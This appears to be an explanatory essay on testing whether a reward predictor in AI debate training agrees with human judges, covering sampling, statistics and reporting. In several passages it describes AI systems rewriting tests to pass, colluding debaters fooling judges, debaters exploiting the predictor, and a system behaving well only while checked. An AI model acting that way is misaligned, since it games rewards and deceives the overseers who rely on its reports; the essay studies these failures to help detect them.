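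They also suggest a more modest way that debate helps with alignment. A coding agent might discover that it can pass its tests by rewriting them. If training often rewards such tricks, the agent could develop a general tendency to act as if the ends justify the means. A critic prevents the mistaken reward by pointing out that the agent rewrote the tests. For this purpose, the judge needs to be accurate rather than similar to a person, so it is a good sign when the judge disagrees with people who miss such tricks.

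This is a better description of how developers are likely to work than the 2018 proposal, in which a predictor learns to copy people. Audits are also rarer than routine judgments, so a developer can give each one experts, tools and plenty of time. This brings the auditor closer to considered judgment than someone who reads a transcript once.

But an auditor of results, like a judge of arguments, is useful only if they can tell good ones from bad ones. Kenton and colleagues used an answer key to check results in their mathematics experiments. For tasks without a key, they suggest using a more powerful model that took no part in the training.

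*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with this argument. It compares a specialised grading model with general language models on tasks such as marking chemistry answers. For 83 of the grading model's confident errors, the researchers also had verdicts from three of the more capable language models. The median of the three verdicts was the same wrong answer in 82 cases. Some of the labels may be wrong, and the study tested grading rather than debate. Still, if a more powerful auditor makes the same mistakes as the judge, its approval is weak evidence that the judge is right.

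Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that debate gives an accurate reward only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, and that two already misaligned systems could collude to fool the judge. They plan to start with systems that aren't misaligned enough to collude, and to train them in a way that discourages it. An agreement rate can't confirm that the systems started out this way, because a person who reads the colluding debaters' transcript may be fooled too.

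If people are auditors, agreement with them shows only that the automated reward is close to the one people would have given after reading the same debates, which is more limited than alignment. A team needs to know this if it has told anyone that human judgment guides the training. A drop in the agreement rate is also a useful warning that the debates, the predictor or the judges have changed, and somebody should find out which.

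A high agreement rate is weak evidence of alignment itself because misaligned systems can easily produce one too. Suppose that 95% of training runs that produce an aligned system show at least 90% agreement on current-policy debates, and that 80% of runs that produce a misaligned system do too, because people and predictors share so many mistakes. A team that was 50% confident its system was aligned should become 54% confident after measuring at least 90% agreement, but only 20% confident after measuring less. These figures are invented, but a high rate will raise confidence less than a low rate reduces it whenever most systems of both kinds would reach the threshold.

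### Perfect agreement without alignment, and the reverse

Suppose a town uses debate to train a system that recommends which bridges to repair. Residents judge the debates, and a reward predictor matches their verdicts on every one, including those from the end of training. The residents are impressed by photographs of rust but not by notes about hairline cracks, even though the cracks are what will bring a bridge down. A debater who honestly explains the cracks loses to one with a good photograph, so the system learns to recommend the rustiest bridges. An engineer with a week to investigate would choose a different bridge. Replacing the predictor with residents who judge every debate themselves wouldn't solve this, because the verdicts would be the same.

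Even if the residents were flawless judges, perfect agreement would not rule out a misaligned system. The system might give sound advice while debates check its answers, then start favouring a particular contractor once the debates stop.

In a second hypothetical town, the system is aligned, but the predictor now agrees with residents on only 55% of debates. Early in training, 80% of the debates were between a sound recommendation and a bad one, and the predictor and the residents agreed on 95% of these. The other 20% were between two equally sound recommendations, where the verdicts were effectively random and matched half the time. Overall agreement was therefore 86%.

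Training then worked as intended, and both debaters now nearly always give sound advice. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out that ties will be common between strong debaters if telling the truth is the winning strategy. By the end of training, only 10% of debates include a bad recommendation. The predictor and the residents still agree on 95% of those and on half of the rest, so overall agreement has fallen to about 55%, even though the predictor is no worse and the town is getting better advice.

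## Checking a reward predictor against people during training

The fall in the second town's agreement rate from 86% to 55% was harmless, but nobody there could have known that from the rate alone. Irving and colleagues propose their check in a single sentence and don't specify which debates to use, how many people should judge them, or what to do when a person and the predictor disagree. A more useful check collects enough information to tell apart the possible causes of a disagreement and to catch mistakes that people and the predictor share.

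### A check in six steps

1. Stop at regular points in training and draw a random sample of current-policy debates. If agreement was high on early debates and is lower on these, something about the debates has probably changed.
2. Draw extra debates from those with the highest rewards. If agreement is much lower on these than on the random sample, the debaters have probably found errors in the predictor. Either player in a proposer-critic debate can do this, so the extra debates should include the most confident wins for each.
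3. Have at least two people judge each debate independently, without seeing the predictor's verdict. If they disagree with each other about as often as with the predictor, many of the debates may simply be close.
4. Include questions with known answers that neither the judges nor the predictor can look up. These expose debates on which people and the predictor agree on the wrong answer.
5. Give the disagreements, and some of the agreements, to a panel with more information and more time. This tests whether the predictor or the person was wrong.
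6. Have new people judge some debates from earlier rounds. An unchanged predictor gives these the same verdicts as before, so a fall in agreement on them points to a change in the human judges or their instructions.

In the second town, step 3 would have shown that residents agreed with one another on only about half of the late debates, and the panel would have found that most of these debates were between two sound recommendations. In the first town, where residents and the predictor both preferred photographs of rust, the first three steps would have revealed no problem. The engineers on a panel would have noticed it, but only if they had reviewed some of the debates on which residents and the predictor agreed.

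Some developers already run regular audits in other kinds of training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of language models, describes auditing for reward hacking throughout training, because a model may discover shortcuts that screening before training missed. An automated grader also removes the reward from any attempt it confirms as a hack. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts, but that figure excludes any that fooled the grader.

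Comparisons between rounds need large samples. With 400 random debates from each round, a fall in agreement from 88% to 80% is unlikely to be chance, but a fall of less than about five points could be. Across ten independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is roughly 40%. The team should therefore decide in advance how large a fall will make it stop training.

### What 300 debates can rule out

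If the predictor disagrees with people on a share r of debates, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n random debates is (1 − r)^n. For r = 1% and n = 300 this is

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049.

A team that finds no disagreement in 300 debates can be 95% confident that the disagreement rate is below about 1%. For n debates with no disagreement, the 95% limit is about 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 debates. At 99% confidence, the limit for 300 debates is about 1.5%.

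The predictor and the panel will almost always disagree on some debates, because people disagree with each other. The rule is more useful for a narrower kind of error, such as the predictor rewarding an answer the panel finds plainly bad. If the panel reviews all 300 debates and finds no such error, the same 1% limit applies. If it finds three, the error rate could be as high as 2.6%.

The limit also covers only debates like those in the sample. It doesn't apply to debates on other topics, debates from later in training, or the highest-scoring debates. In the earlier example of a proposer that keeps the best of 64 answers, an error in 1% of transcripts appeared in 47% of the selected ones.

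### Sampling the highest rewards

Suppose that 40 of the 10,000 debates at some stage contain a trick that fools the predictor and earns a very high reward. A random sample of 300 debates has a 30% chance of containing none of them. If all 40 are among the 500 debates with the highest rewards, a random sample of 200 from those 500 would contain 16 of them on average. These few debates are worth the extra attention because training can make a rewarded trick more common.

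Oversampling distorts the overall rate unless the team corrects for it with weights. Here is an invented result from sampling 200 of the 500 highest-reward debates and 200 of the other 9,500.

| | Debates | Sampled | Disagreements | Debates each sampled one represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rewards | 500 | 200 | 60 | 2.5 |
| All others | 9,500 | 200 | 20 | 47.5 |

The unweighted disagreement rate is 80 out of 400, or 20%. The weighted estimate is

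(60 × 2.5 + 20 × 47.5) / 10,000 = 11%.

Its margin of error is about 4 points, compared with about 3 for a simple random sample of 400, but the team can estimate the disagreement rate among the highest-reward debates to within about 6 points. A simple random sample would contain only about 20 of those debates, so the margin there would be about 20 points.

Weights work only if the team knows each debate's chance of being selected. Staff who browse transcripts and pick suspicious ones may well find tricks that a sample misses, but the debates they pick can't be counted in the rate.

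Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, recommend a different kind of targeting that collects human labels mainly where the model is uncertain. When the model's uncertainty matches its errors, this gives narrower intervals for the same number of labels. It suits a reward predictor badly because debaters learn to produce transcripts that the predictor scores confidently but wrongly, and this method would rarely select those. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can lead to noisy estimates and wide intervals. This happens because debates that are unlikely to be selected get large weights. A debate with a 1 in 500 chance of selection counts as 500 debates, so a single disagreement there raises the estimated disagreement rate for 10,000 debates by five percentage points.

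### Correcting many automated verdicts with a few human ones

A team will also want to know how often people would favour the proposer, because if only the predictor's figure rises, the cause may be judge hacking. People can't judge all 10,000 debates, but the team can use their verdicts on a few hundred to correct the predictor's verdicts on the rest.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) call this method prediction-powered inference, in a paper of the same name. Let f be the predictor's verdict and Y the human verdict, each 1 for the proposer and 0 for the critic. With N debates that only the predictor judges and n that both judge, the estimate is

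(1/N) Σ f − (1/n) Σ (f − Y),

where the first sum runs over the N debates and the second over the n. The first term is how often the predictor favours the proposer, and the second is how much more often it does so than people. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 √(var(f − Y)/n + var(f)/N).

Suppose the predictor favours the proposer in 70% of 10,000 debates. On 400 other random debates from the same stage, people favour the proposer 6 points less often than the predictor does, so the corrected figure is 64%. If the predictor and people agree on 80% of the 400, they disagree on 80 debates. The predictor favours the proposer in 52 of these and people do in 28, a difference of 24 debates, or 6 points. The variance of f − Y is then 0.20 − 0.06² ≈ 0.196, and the margin of error is about 4.4 points. The 400 human verdicts alone would give 4.7 points, so the 10,000 automated verdicts reduce the margin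 by only about 0.3 points.

They add much more when agreement is high. The table compares this case with one in which agreement is 95% and the gap is 3 points. The last column uses a tuned version of the formula, which multiplies f by a number λ wherever it appears. Setting λ to 0 ignores the predictor, and setting it to 1 gives the formula above. The best value here is about 0.56 at 80% agreement and 0.87 at 95%.

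| Agreement | Corrected figure | Margin from human verdicts alone | Margin with the formula | Margin with the tuned formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 4.7 points | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| 95% | 67% | 4.6 points | 2.4 | 2.3 |

At 95% agreement, the untuned formula gives an estimate from the 400 human verdicts about as precise as one from 1,540 verdicts without the predictor. The same arithmetic gives the number of human verdicts needed for a margin of error of 3 points, which is about 920 at 80% agreement and 230 at 95%. Without the predictor, either case would take more than 940. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning sample sizes and warns that researchers who treat predictions as human labels will collect too few real human labels.

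### How much human work this can save

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compares translation systems and shows that the tuned formula saves a share of the human work roughly equal to the squared correlation between the human and automated score differences. Using the correlation between verdicts instead, the same rule gives savings of about 31% and 79% in the two examples above.

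Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the saving can't exceed half when the automated judge's rate of agreement with people is no higher than the score the researchers are estimating. This holds for any unbiased correction based on random samples, however many automated verdicts there are. The limit doesn't apply to either example, because agreement of 80% and 95% is well above the scores of 64% and 67%. It would apply if the proposer improved until people favoured it in 90% of debates and the predictor agreed with them in 88%.

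A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee any saving. If people and the predictor each accept 95% of answers independently of each other, they agree on 90.5% of debates, but the predictor's verdicts are useless for the correction. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with language models as judges, savings of more than half were rare and occurred when strong models judged much weaker ones. They expect larger savings where judging is much easier than the task, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. The case for reward predictors in debate depends on judging being much easier than the task, so a team that finds only small savings has some reason to doubt that case.

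When the sample is very small, the tuned formula can do worse than human verdicts alone, because the team has to estimate λ from the same few debates. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normally distributed data, the formula helps only if the correlation is at least 1/√(n − 2). That minimum is 0.14 for 50 human verdicts and 0.05 for 400. Verdicts aren't normally distributed, but a predictor good enough to supply rewards should easily exceed this minimum.

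The more serious danger is using old human verdicts to correct new automated ones. Prediction-powered inference assumes that both sets of debates come from the same source. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that still works when the share of good answers changes. If the predictor accepts a share p of all answers, a share s of those that people accept, and rejects a share t of those that people reject, then people accept

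(p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1).

In the earlier example with 400 proposer-critic debates, the predictor accepted 90% of the answers that people accepted and rejected 50% of those that people rejected. It accepted 80% of answers overall, against 75% for people. Later in training it accepts 84%. Subtracting the old gap of 5 points gives an estimate of 79% for people, while Lee and colleagues' formula gives (0.84 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.50 − 1) = 85%. The 85% is right if the proposer has simply improved. But if the proposer has learned to fool the predictor, which now rejects only 20% of the answers that people would reject, then people would accept just 40% of the answers and both estimates would be far too high. New human verdicts are needed to tell which has happened.

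### Settling disagreements

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an older, imperfect one. They often run a third test only on the patients for whom the two disagree, then replace the older test's result wherever the third contradicts it. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises against this practice because the practice assumes that the two tests are right whenever they agree.

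Also, overwriting people's verdicts can only raise the agreement rate. In the earlier panel example, the predictor and a person disagreed on 80 of 400 debates, and reviewers sided with the predictor on 50 of them. Replacing the person's verdict on those 50 would raise agreement from 80% to 92.5%, although the predictor was right on only about 84.5% of debates. A panel that decided by coin toss would still raise agreement to about 90%.

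The team should therefore leave the original verdicts as they are and report the panel's findings separately. As in that example, the panel should also review a random sample of agreements, without being told which debates those are. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* works out the statistics for this design. The FDA warns against dropping results that remain unclear and suggests calculating the figures twice, counting the unclear results first one way and then the other.

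### Retraining the predictor and testing it again

When the check finds errors, the obvious next step is to train the predictor on the new human verdicts. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds of ordinary chatbot training, using a large reward model in place of human judges. In each round they collected preferences between new responses to 1,000 instructions, retrained a smaller reward model and trained the chatbot against it. The reward models became harder to exploit and the chatbot's responses improved, but most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

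Pooling the data from every round worked much better than using only the latest round's data or a fixed amount sampled from all rounds. Restarting each round from the original chatbot was reliable but limited how far training could go, while chatbots that carried over earlier training often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. A team training debaters may face the same choice, since a better predictor doesn't immediately remove the habits that debaters learned from the old one. But Wolf and colleagues' experiments had no opponent to expose errors and no inconsistent human judges, so their figures may not carry over to debate.

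The retrained predictor must again be tested on debates it was not trained on, because memorised verdicts would inflate its agreement and make the gap in the prediction-powered formula look too small. It is sensible to test the predictor currently supplying rewards on each new batch of human verdicts before adding that batch to the training data. The retrained predictor then needs to be tested on different questions, and tested again after the debaters have trained against it.

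The team should also leave some questions unused until the end. If it tests ten retrained predictors on the same debates and keeps the best, that predictor's score is partly luck, even though none of the ten trained on those debates.

### When debates are very long

A person who reads 240 words a minute needs about six minutes for a 1,500-word transcript. Having two people read each of 400 debates would take about 83 hours in total, which most laboratories could manage at several points in training. A transcript of a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or 52 hours of reading. Having two people read each of 400 such transcripts would take about twenty years of full-time work in total. If the team had time for only one reader for each of 30 transcripts and found no disagreement, it could conclude only that the disagreement rate is below about 10%.

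Irving and colleagues suggest that when an answer is too long to read, the debaters should reveal only small parts of it. People and the predictor can then judge the same short transcript, which makes the check practical again. But agreement between people and the predictor then covers only what the debaters chose to reveal, so the panel should also examine a few complete answers, with software tools and plenty of time.

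Slow human verdicts also go out of date. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that researchers usually collect human labels separately from training, which causes delays and can leave the labels describing an older version of the model. If judging takes two weeks and training continues meanwhile, the verdicts describe the debaters as they were two weeks earlier. The team can pause training until the verdicts arrive, or save copies of the debaters so it can return to one if the verdicts are bad.

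### What to report

The FDA asks for the full table of results, confidence intervals and an account of every case left out. For debates, a report of agreement should state:

- whether the automated judge is a reward predictor or a prompted judge, and what it learned from
- who the human judges were, how the team selected them, and what instructions and background material they had
- which stage of training the debates came from, how the team drew them, and how many it left out and why
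- the table of verdicts in numbers of debates, with the highest-reward debates shown separately
- the agreement rate, chance-corrected agreement and the share of each kind of human verdict that the predictor matched, with intervals that allow for repeated questions
- how often two people agreed on the same debates
- how often each judge, and both together, were wrong on questions with known answers
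- what the panel decided about the disagreements and the sampled agreements, including the cases it couldn't settle
- whether anyone used the test verdicts to train or choose the predictor, and how much training took place after the check
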